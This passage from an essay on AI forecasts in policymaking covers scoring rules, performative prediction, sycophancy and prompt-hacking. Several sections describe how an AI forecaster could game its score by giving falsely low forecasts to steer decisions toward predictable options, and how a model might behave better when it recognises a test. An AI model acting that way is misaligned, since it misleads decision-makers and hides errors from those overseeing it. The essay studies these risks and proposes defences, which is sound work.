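If the forecaster is honest, the city adopts A and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average. If the forecaster says 5% for A and 10% for B, the city adopts B and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 on average. The lie about A doesn't reduce the forecaster's earnings, because the city never tries A.

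The lie also can't be detected from the forecaster's record. Over a hundred such decisions, the adopted programs would succeed about 10% of the time, as forecast, so the forecaster would look well calibrated even though it had steered the city away from the better program every time.

With two options, a forecaster gains by lying only when their chances of success add up to less than 100%, because the worse option is then the more predictable one. Chances of 20% and 5% give it a reason to lie, but chances of 90% and 60% do not. The danger of lying is therefore greatest for ambitious policies that will probably fail but are still the best available. It is smaller for rare disasters, where the safer option is usually also the more predictable. In the invented model of the pause law, the risk of disaster is 6.5% with the law and 8.7% without it, so a forecaster would lose by steering Congress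 toward the higher risk.

Othman and Sandholm published a similar example in 2010, with chances of 50% and 25%. They also proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee that this is the right option, unless the rule itself favors some outcomes over others (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

Boeken and colleagues proved more generally that any ordinary scoring rule will fail in some cases if the person designing the score knows nothing about how forecasts lead to decisions. In the worst of these cases, even the forecast for the adopted option is false.

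### Choosing at random

Randomizing the decision, which can remove confounding, can also remove the incentive to steer. The city gives every option some chance of adoption and divides the score by that chance. If it adopts A with probability φ and B with probability 1 − φ, and the forecasts would earn average scores of S_A and S_B, the expected reward is

φ × S_A/φ + (1 − φ) × S_B/(1 − φ) = S_A + S_B.

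The probabilities cancel, so each forecast counts in full however unlikely the city is to adopt that option. In the example, an honest forecaster now scores 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average. Saying 5% for A lowers the expected score for A to about 0.46 and the total to about 1.37. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

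Sometimes going against the higher forecast leads to worse decisions on average. If the city follows the higher forecast 90% of the time, its chance of success falls from 60% to 55%. Following it 99% of the time gives a 59.5% chance, but the city must then multiply the score for B by 100. The forecaster's pay then depends heavily on chance, and a forecaster who dislikes risk may not simply maximize average pay.

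Hudson also points out that if the decision-maker takes an option only once in 10,000 cases, an AI forecaster in training gets almost no data on that option to learn from.

### Paying for success, or for predicting a pilot

The city could instead pay the forecaster $1 if the adopted program succeeds. An honest forecaster then earns 60 cents on average, and one who steers the city toward B earns 10 cents. But the forecaster has no reason to get the numbers right, since reporting 99% for A and 1% for B also gets A adopted.

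Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy fixes this, if the city knows that the options differ by more than the bonus is worth. With a bonus of 40 cents times the accuracy score, a forecaster earns about 90 cents by being honest, 84 cents by exaggerating A to 99%, and 46 cents by steering the city toward B.

This method needs a definition of success that covers everything the city cares about, and few policies have one. Rewarding the forecaster according to the mayor's satisfaction would give it a reason to influence what satisfies the mayor. The method also gives an AI forecaster a goal about what happens in the world, which many proposals for safe AI predictors try to avoid.

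Proxy forecasts avoid both random choice and payment for success. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes scoring forecasters on something the decision-maker already knows but they don't. For example, the city could run a small pilot of each program and keep the results secret. It would ask experts to predict the pilots' results, pay them for accuracy, and adopt whichever program looks best. The pilots' results are the same whatever the city decides, so the experts can't improve their scores by steering its decision.

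The city has to convert the experts' answers about the pilots back into probabilities that the programs would succeed. Suppose a pilot goes well two times in three if the program would succeed and one time in three if it would fail. An expert who gives A a 60% chance of success should put the probability that its pilot went well at 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 53%. For B, which the expert gives a 10% chance, the answer is about 37%. The city can reverse the calculation only if it knows how reliable pilots are, or can learn this from many similar decisions.

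Experts also earn nothing for sharing knowledge that a pilot's results can't reflect. An expert who knows that the area's largest employer will close next year, after the pilot ends, has no reason to mention it.

If the city has no evidence of its own, it can offer one expert a share of the benefits and use that expert's private evidence as the proxy. Another version pays two experts for agreeing with each other, which has the weaknesses of other rewards for agreement. The paper tested only the version in which the decision-maker has private evidence, and only on simulated learners, which did about as well as an ideal calculation that used everyone's information.

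### Experts with a stake

So far we have assumed that the forecaster cares only about its score. Many experts, such as a manager whose division would receive the funding, also care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so may have a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

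A forecaster loses little by lying when its honest forecast is near the point where the decision changes. In an invented example, the mayor will book the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster gets a $100 kickback for the booking. The mayor pays the forecaster $200 times its accuracy score. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, so an honest forecast earns it $158 on average. Forecasting 40% lowers that to $156 but brings in the $100 kickback.

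Boutilier solves this by subtracting the expert's stake from the payment. If the mayor deducts $100 whenever she books the hall, the expert earns $156 in total by saying 40% and $158 by being honest. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty the best choice for such an expert must have this form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide.

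The mayor may not know the size of the stake. If she deducts only $90, the remaining $10 is enough to make the forecaster exaggerate by up to 22 points when that would change the decision. Making the accuracy payment ten times as large reduces the maximum exaggeration to 7 points. Boutilier proved similar limits on exaggeration for many payment rules. These limits also keep the mayor's losses small, because the forecaster has most reason to lie when the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall.

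A bigger difficulty is that the forecaster can refuse to take part. If the forecaster expects the mayor to book the hall anyway, the payment must make up for the kickback the forecaster might lose by being honest. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, or whose stake is small compared with the value of the decision.

The mayor's choice in this example doesn't affect the weather, but a policy usually affects the outcome being forecast. Subtracting the expert's stake would therefore still leave the expert's incentive to steer the decision toward options with predictable outcomes.

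AI forecasters raise the same concern when their makers have a stake in the decision. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5, and a law pausing AI training would affect Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the company biased Opus 5's forecasts about the pause, but a legislator can't offset the company's stake by adjusting the subscription fee, because the size of the stake is unknown. Asking models from companies with different interests would be a partial check.

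### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from the "performative utterance" in philosophy, a statement that is itself an action, such as a promise.

Sometimes no forecast can be right. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to no wave, and a forecast of 10% leads to a wave.

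Conditional forecasts solve this problem. A forecast that gives a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and 0% with it is right whatever officials do, because the forecast affects the wave only through their decision. This is a good reason to ask for both branches. But if one branch is more predictable than the other, the forecaster again has a reason to steer the decision toward it.

Other forecasts make themselves come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take out their money if a run looks likely. If the AI says p, the true chance of a run becomes

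p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts are exactly right once readers have seen them: 10%, 60% and 90%. None of them earns the best score:

| Forecast | True chance after readers see it | Average score (1 minus squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

A forecaster who cared only about the score would say that a bank run was certain. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but it would still improve the score by making the outcome more predictable. The forecaster would also be indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run, while the bank's customers would prefer 10%.

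Distortions are smaller when the forecaster has less influence on the outcome. Suppose each extra percentage point in a forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points, and a forecast of 72.5% would be exactly right. The forecaster gets the best score by saying 80%, which moves the true chance to only 74%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the error can't exceed a limit that grows with the forecaster's influence. In their simulations, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

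For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules keep the best-scoring forecast close to the truth, but they reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Under such a rule, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth arbitrarily small.

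### What training rewards

An AI forecaster doesn't necessarily try to maximize its score, even if its maker used scores to train it. What it learns depends on how the training works.

The safest case is a model trained on old questions. Its forecasts could not have affected those outcomes, so it never scored better by steering them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that this is only limited reassurance. Because the training data contain no cases in which the model's forecasts changed the outcome, training also never penalizes the model for taking its influence into account. It is therefore unclear how the model will behave once officials start reading its forecasts.

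Training on newer questions can also be safe if each update treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast toward it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process leads to forecasts that are correct once people have seen them. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% would drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%. Both end up correct, but what happens to the bank depends on where the forecast started.

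Training rewards steering decisions when the model's score reflects all the effects of its forecast, including what people did after reading it. Reinforcement learning on live questions could work this way. The model would give different answers, officials would act on them, and training would reinforce the answers that scored best.

Hudson lists other ways a model could come to steer decisions through its forecasts. It might consider several possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Competition could also favor steering without anyone intending it. If a company keeps the version of its model with the best live record, or customers move to the company with the best record, a version that makes decisions more predictable has an advantage.

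The size of the effect depends on how much influence the forecast has. A forecast of share prices made for one small investor can hardly affect those prices, but a forecast of which of two programs will succeed may determine which one a ministry tries.

### Asking about worlds where nobody reads the forecast

Researchers have proposed several designs for AI predictors that would have no incentive to steer outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world and look for safe questions to ask it. They worry most that a model might predict what another, possibly malign, AI system would write, but also that it might choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall can make it fall by prompting people to sell, since even those who dislike that result would be better off selling.

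One of their proposals is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People could commit in advance to ignoring the model's answer whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and then ask the model to predict that case. A company could do something similar in training by sealing a random 1% of forecasts and scoring only those. The model could not improve its score by using its forecasts to steer the outcome, because nobody would have read the ones that were scored.

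Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this idea because other AI systems might predict what the model would have said and act on that, so its answer could still matter. They see somewhat more hope in asking about a world without any powerful AI systems. That may work for a question about a congestion charge, but not for one about pausing AI training, because powerful AI systems are the subject of that question.

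Another proposal is to ask only about the past, which no forecast can change. This would suit counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the pause law had passed last year. But if a model has information about what actually happened, its answers may stay too close to that outcome.

Their third proposal is a model that never considers the effects of its own forecasts. They say that this property is hard to define, and that nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce it.

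### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and reward each one by the difference between its own score and the others' average. Adopting an easily predicted program raises all their scores equally, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In the simplest version, the city judges each program by its most favorable forecast. Suppose Ruth says 5% for program A and Sam honestly says 60%, while both say 10% for B. The city adopts A, and Ruth loses 0.30 on average while Sam gains the same amount. If Ruth instead exaggerates B's chance to 90%, the city adopts B and she loses 0.64 on average. If both say 5% for A, either of them can profit by switching to the truth, so lying together isn't stable either.

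Hudson proved that this arrangement gives the decision-maker the best option and an honest forecast for it, without the decision-maker having to choose at random. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule can do this without favoring some outcomes, so developers can't expect such incentives to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information and make mistakes, so judging each program by its most favorable forecast would favor whichever program had the most overoptimistic forecaster. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works when there are two forecasters, which reduces this problem.

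Using two copies of the same AI model could remove the incentive to be truthful. If they always give the same answer, each scores zero whatever that answer is, so neither lowers its score by steering the decision. Hudson's main proof assumes that each forecaster treats the other's answer as fixed, and two copies may not.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the training. Its system, the Predictor, would use a fixed set of data to estimate the probability of any statement. The data would record most text as "someone claimed this", so that the system learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them or their goals.

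The main rule is that no training signal may depend on what happens after anyone uses the forecasts. Developers therefore may not reward the model for good results in the world or choose between versions of it by their accuracy after release. They could add later events to the data only for a new round of training.

In the paper, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training target. The chance of getting a dangerous one is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but measure neither.

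The proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A small distortion in a single forecast, just enough to make a city reject a good program, could easily fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate forecasts.

For self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper proposes having separate software predict and choose. The Predictor would estimate what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. Other software would then choose among the self-consistent forecasts, using criteria that people can inspect. In the bank example, that software could publish 10% rather than 90%. This is better than leaving the choice to chance, but whoever writes the criteria would be making policy.

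*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the proposal, acknowledges that a predictor that tried to maximize its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. The training rule is meant to prevent that, but it conflicts with how companies and customers judge AI forecasters today, largely by accuracy on live questions. A compromise would be to compare versions of a forecaster only on questions where nobody acted on the forecasts.

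### Do AI forecasters steer?

The theorems prove that a forecaster can benefit from steering the decision. They don't show whether an AI forecaster would learn to do so, and the evidence on that so far comes from very simple simulations.

Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The networks learned to steer the decision-maker's choices through their forecasts. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, while their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving, whereas they kept improving when the networks competed under Hudson's rule. Competition also removed most of the steering from networks that had already learned it. But Hudson designed the training to give the networks credit for influencing the decision, so the experiment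 doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated forecasters that learned by trial and error to advise on which of two urns to choose. When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the higher forecast, some forecasters learned to give a falsely low forecast for the rival urn. Most learned to be honest, even though lying would have earned them a higher score. When the decision-maker chose the urn with the lower forecast 10% of the time and adjusted the scores, the forecasters learned to report accurately.

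The honest majority is mildly reassuring, but perhaps only about simple learners. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that a small lie often lowers the score without changing the decision, so a forecaster that learns in small steps may never discover that a big lie can raise its score. A language model that can reason about how its forecasts will be used wouldn't need to find this out by trial and error.

None of these experiments tested a language model on real policies. Good accuracy scores can't rule out steering, because a false forecast about a policy that is then rejected never gets scored. FutureSearch's tool for causal forecasts makes this concern more pressing because it tells the model that its forecast will influence the decision. The tool does this to stop the model from treating the decision as evidence about the world, but a model would need the same information to steer.

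Researchers could test for steering in a simulated world like Freeciv. They could ask a model to forecast the results of two options, telling it that the forecasts are only for the record. Then they could ask again, telling it that a player will take the option with the higher forecast and that only that forecast will count. If the model repeatedly gave the better but less predictable option a lower forecast in the second version, it would be steering. A model that recognized the test might behave better than usual, so finding no steering would be weaker evidence than finding it.

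## What happens when policymakers rely on these forecasts?

Steering and other errors in a forecast do harm only when somebody acts on it. Governments already use AI to prepare policy advice, but most of the uses they have confirmed do not involve forecasting what each option would do.

### Who uses AI forecasts now?

Some of the clearest public evidence comes from Britain, where the charity Nesta has built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarizes research on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports pilots with 10 users in the Cabinet Office and 40 in the Department of Health and Social Care. A researcher at the health department said that the tool saved a lot of time finding out what other countries had tried, but that weighing the evidence took as long as before. Nesta also thinks such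 tools could help test what proposed spending would achieve. That would be close to a causal forecast, but users in the pilots mostly valued quick access to evidence.

*Whitehall 'exploring' using AI to help intervention decisions* (Peters, 2026) reports that the UK government is also considering using AI to check local councils for the warning signs that lead ministers to step in. Such a tool could repeat a mistake that Zhang and Coston found in code for child-welfare hotlines. It might judge a council safe when its records look good only because earlier help had worked.

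None of the following examples shows a government choosing between policies by comparing AI forecasts for each, though an intelligence agency that did so would have little reason to announce it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that the US military uses AI to get information to commanders faster when they choose targets in the war against Iran, but this isn't policy forecasting. Intelligence agencies have experimented with crowds of human forecasters. Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* discusses the UK's Cosmic Bazaar and a prediction market that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence tried out. The AI forecasting startup Mantic hopes to serve governments, but UKTN's *AI startup that 'predicts' world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025) names no government customer.

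Grantmakers come closer. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, have often predicted the main results of grants they approved. GiveWell (2024), which recommends charities to donors, publishes its researchers' predictions alongside its grants. These predictions come from people, but FutureSearch has tried the same thing with AI. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how the company ran its tool on 18 proposals for AI safety work, each at three levels of funding. The tool forecast the chance that by the end of 2028 an outside organization or public figure would take some costly public action based on the project's work. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* lists five of the results, and the last column here divides the gain by the size of the grant:

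| Organization | Full grant | Chance with $0 | Chance with full grant | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 points |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |

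Each row of the last column measures something different, so a donor who read the column as a ranking of charities would be mistaken. ControlAI succeeds if 250 parliamentarians from outside the US sign its campaign statements, and Transluce succeeds if two AI laboratories or government institutes use its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch, which ran the exercise to demonstrate its own product, warns that the figures don't show which project is worthier. Each project will receive only one level of funding, so only the forecast for that level can be checked against what happens.

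### Scenarios without probabilities

The UK's Government Office for Science helps departments plan for AI without forecasting. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible futures. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and badly controlled systems pose severe risks.

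For the first version of its scenarios, in 2023, GO-Science chose five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme values, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most useful. The new version has six factors because it separates job losses from how widely people use AI. GO-Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and it assumes no new UK policies so that departments can add their own and ask how each would perform.

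Suppose a £1 billion retraining program would bring £2 billion in benefits in four of the scenarios and nothing in Take-Off, where AI soon takes the new jobs too. Officials can use the exercise to identify what could ruin the program and what to watch for. But the program is worth its cost only if the chance of Take-Off is below 50%, and the exercise doesn't estimate that chance, so officials can't decide from it whether to fund the program.

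One advantage of scenarios over a simple pair of conditional forecasts is that they hold the background fixed, much as separating calm years from crisis years removed the misleading comparison for the pause law. A department could therefore ask an AI forecaster how a policy would perform in each scenario. The answer would still depend on someone's judgment of what the policy would do, which nobody can check for scenarios that don't happen.

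Another reason to prefer scenarios is that officials have to think them through. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because in both cases the person asking misses the experience of working out the answer. A good planning exercise also gets experts and decision-makers into the same room. The objection is fair when a forecast replaces the meeting, but officials could also bring an AI forecast to the meeting and argue about it.

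### Advice without the caveats

When an official asks an AI system for a recommendation, the system may present a correlation as a causal effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using six business cases in which a correlation could have explanations other than the apparent cause. In one case, staff wrote reports 40% faster after they started using AI, but workflow changes made at the same time could explain the gain.

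When a prompt asked for an academic analysis of cause and effect, 92% to 100% of each model's answers named a specific problem, such as a confounder. When it gave the same figures but asked for management advice, only 7% to 18% did. Almost all the management answers that did came from one case, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five cases, the user wanted a proposal or a way to present one, and 1 of 200 answers named a problem.

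The comparison is a little unfair, because the academic prompt explicitly asked for causal scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, and Okumura checked only 50 of them by hand, all from one model. But the practical prompts are much like what a minister's office would type, and the drop is far too large for a few grading errors to explain.

After a single follow-up sentence asking the models to reconsider from a causal perspective, the share of answers that named a problem rose to 73% for Gemini and to between 93% and 100% for the others. A department could build that sentence into its software so that officials wouldn't have to remember to ask. The resulting warning would help, but officials still wouldn't know the size of the effect.

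### Describing the alternatives

A policy's supporters can make it look better by describing a worse alternative. When a policymaker does nothing, other people usually still act. For example, a charity might have a 70% chance of success if it gets $1 million and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If there is a 40% chance that another donor will pay when you decline, the charity's chance of success without your money is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%, so your grant adds 30 percentage points. A forecaster told to assume that no other donor will step in would estimate that the grant adds 50.

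FutureSearch's grant forecasts allowed for other donors stepping in, but the sample code in its guide has the tool assume that they won't. Either assumption is reasonable for some donors, but an applicant would prefer the second because it makes the grant's effect look larger. Similarly, a ministry that wants a reform could compare it with a future in which every other agency does nothing.

Officials also describe alternatives unfairly when they don't use AI, and an AI forecast at least leaves a written question to inspect. If a minister says that the health service will collapse without a reform, nobody can test how much that prediction depends on an unfair description of the alternative. With an AI forecast, a critic can change one sentence of the question, run it again, and see whether the reform still looks better.

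An official can also bias a forecast accidentally by mentioning an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on seven families of models, in which simply stating the user's belief led the models to agree with wrong answers 64% of the time on average. The usual explanation is that models learn to flatter users because companies train them partly on what users approve of.

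That explanation may be incomplete. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often move toward a claim whether or not the user endorses it, and that they move further when the source seems reliable. When a reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user. So a lobbyist's figure in the briefing papers could shift a forecast more than the minister's hunch, especially if the papers attribute the figure to a respected institute.

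Some of a forecast's movement toward the user's opinion is sensible, because opinions can contain information. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate this from deference to the user, by asking for a probability with no opinion, then with someone else's opinion, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. If the answers are 30%, 36% and 48%, the first 6 percentage points are a response to the opinion as evidence, and the other 12 depend only on whose opinion it is. An office that doesn't want to run this test could leave its views out of the question.

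### Two presidents, one economy

Models may also favor one side before anyone states an opinion. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis asked several older models what 2025 would look like if Kamala Harris won the 2024 US presidential election and if Donald Trump won. Ghenis had the models write a scene set in January 2026 in which an official economist reviews the past year's figures, because earlier research had found that such stories improve forecasts. Ghenis ran each model 500 times for each measure.

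GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok all predicted better results under Harris. The first and last of these differed a lot on how much better:

| Advantage under Harris | GPT-4o | Grok | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fine-particle air pollution (micrograms per cubic meter) | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.2 |
| Lower poverty rate (percentage points) | 1.76 | 3.42 | 1.9 |
| Higher GDP per person (2017 dollars) | 388 | 802 | 2.1 |

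Claude and Gemini refused to answer. The other three models favored Harris, but models share many of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that she would have done better. A campaign could still have quoted them as three independent experts. Their agreement doesn't prove political bias either, because the prompt conditions on who won. Voters tend to keep the governing party when the economy is strong, so a Harris victory would have been slight evidence that she was inheriting a strong economy. The forecasts combine this effect with any real difference between the candidates' policies and any slant in the models.

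Newer models may lean differently or not at all. The problem of checking them would be the same, because Trump won and nobody can observe 2025 under Harris. (The refusals don't solve it either. If the cautious models decline to answer, officials hear only from the others.)

These models should be compared with real human experts, who are not always neutral. When Tetlock asked experts about a world without Reagan's presidency, their answers followed their politics. An official can at least ask a model the same question again with the parties' names removed and only the policies described. If the predicted advantage shrinks, the names accounted for part of it.

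### Asking until the answer suits

AI forecasts vary between runs, so anyone who wants a particular answer can keep asking. Suppose a model predicts, on average, that a policy will have no effect, but the difference between its forecasts with and without the policy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Someone who runs the comparison ten times and reports only the most favorable result will, on average, show a benefit of nearly 9 points.

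Changing the wording of a prompt gives even more freedom. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. An official can do this without being dishonest, by "fixing" only the prompts that give unwelcome answers. There may also be no correct method to appeal to. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of using models to analyze 63 United Nations documents and found no technical test for choosing among them, according to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

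In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publish their exact prompt and settings in advance, along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released. This prevents researchers from tuning the prompt to the model, since the model doesn't exist yet when they publish the prompt.

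The researchers tested the idea on tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any substantial number of "AI" verdicts had to be false. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, a set-up that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in about 73% of cases. When the researchers tested a model released after they had published their plan, six of seven false results disappeared.

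These were classification tasks. With forecasts, a newer model's answer may differ for good reasons, because the model has more recent information. The defense also can't remove a slant that the old and new models share. It would suit a white paper that takes a year to write, since new models arrive every few months. For a decision due within days, a simpler rule is to fix the number of runs beforehand and report them all. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) likewise recommends showing the full spread of results from several models and prompts.

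### How much do people trust the number?

FutureSearch's forecast that a US law on AI incidents "buys about thirteen and a half months" sounds like a measurement, but the ranges behind it are wide. This precision could mislead people, depending on how they use such numbers, and recent experiments on this have had mixed results.

In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then gave a final answer. They put a weight of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI system and 0.55 on advice from a personal AI assistant. At a weight of 0.65, someone who had guessed 20 and saw an AI forecast of 60 would end up at 46. Final forecasts were more accurate on average, so using the advice helped. By another measure in the same experiment, people gave a personal AI's advice about as much weight as a human expert's (0.41 and 0.44), so they did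 not treat AI as infallible.

When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave the two together a weight of 0.65, the same as for the company's system alone. That is reassuring, because a second AI system often makes the same mistakes as the first, so its advice should count for less than an independent opinion.

People often fail to spot which AI advice to reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, which means they followed more than 60% of the wrong advice. They were right in at most 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the AI. More detailed displays of the AI's evidence changed how often people followed its advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

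The people who most need correcting may also be the least likely to accept it. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that an AI's answer improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points less for confident participants than for others. A minister with a firm view might dismiss a forecast that a junior analyst would accept too readily.

The tasks in these experiments had known answers, so people could in principle have learned when to trust the AI, but a policymaker comparing two branches has no such answers to learn from. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to help the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on machines, but awareness is of limited use to someone who can't tell which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also calls the law's recognition of the problem vague.

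A better remedy for false precision than replacing numbers with words is to show the range for the *difference* between the options, with a sentence on what kind of evidence supports it. Tetlock points out that an expert who warns of "a distinct possibility" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% one, and so can never be clearly wrong. Harvard Kennedy School's (2026) account of a conference panel also reports his view that eminent forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because they could lose status if a number were wrong.

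### One model in every department

Suppose ten agencies each make a decision with the help of their own analyst, and each analyst has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more agencies go wrong is about 0.2%. If all ten instead consult the same model about similar questions, and the model has the same 10% chance of a serious mistake that carries over to every agency, the chance is 10%. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, but a government can absorb one failed program much more easily than ten at once.

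Using different models helps less when they share a bias. Spiro found that three older models made similar errors and that all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Agencies using such models might all become too worried when they ask whether a danger will materialize and too hopeful when they ask whether a program will succeed. Asking each question both ways and averaging the answers could cancel some of this bias. If a model gives 40% for success and 80% for failure, the second answer implies a 20% chance of success, and the average is 30%.

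So far there is little sign that the models' errors have spread to good human forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but their movement toward the truth explained the shift. The study was too small to rule out copying, with only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy, since their Brier score of 0.084 was far better than the best model's 0.161. An overworked official without a forecasting record may have more reason to do so.

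Government economists who went to the same few universities share errors too, as the lost-wallet forecasts showed. The problem is more extreme with an AI model because every department can use the same one at the same time.

### Learning from half the evidence

Nobody sees how a rejected policy would have turned out, so a mistaken forecast about it can go uncorrected for years. If an AI forecaster is always too pessimistic about one kind of reform, officials will keep rejecting that reform and never see evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Their confidence in the forecaster may even grow, because its forecasts for the policies they adopt prove accurate.

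*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how people handle AI advice when they aren't told whether it was right. Participants judged from images whether someone was over 21, then saw which answer an AI rated more likely. They tended to stick with their first answer, and their reaction depended on whether the AI agreed with them. They didn't seem to treat the advice as evidence with a particular strength, and the group as a whole didn't learn over time. The experiment didn't test whether feedback would fix this.

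Officials can also come to accept an unchecked forecast as fact. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) discuss simulations in which language models play members of the public. They warn that once a result enters the official record, later officials may treat it as an established baseline and even adjust new models to match it. Forecasts of what would have happened without a law are especially vulnerable to this, because there will never be statistics to correct them.

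The same paper discusses who is to blame when a policy fails. The minister can blame the forecast, the agency that commissioned it can blame the software company, and the company can say it only answered the question. People harmed by the policy may then struggle to challenge it in court, because discrimination law generally requires a decision that they can trace to somebody. Luo and colleagues suggest that such tools appeal to politicians partly because they spread responsibility in this way.

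They also argue that the opposite could happen, because AI is unpopular with American voters and a politician who seemed to have handed a decision to a machine could lose support. Both pressures are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how visible the decision is. A president would find it hard to blame a chatbot for a war, but an agency that quietly changes who qualifies for a benefit might find it easier. Ministers already blame consultants and official forecasters, and could blame AI in the same way.

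### How officials decide now

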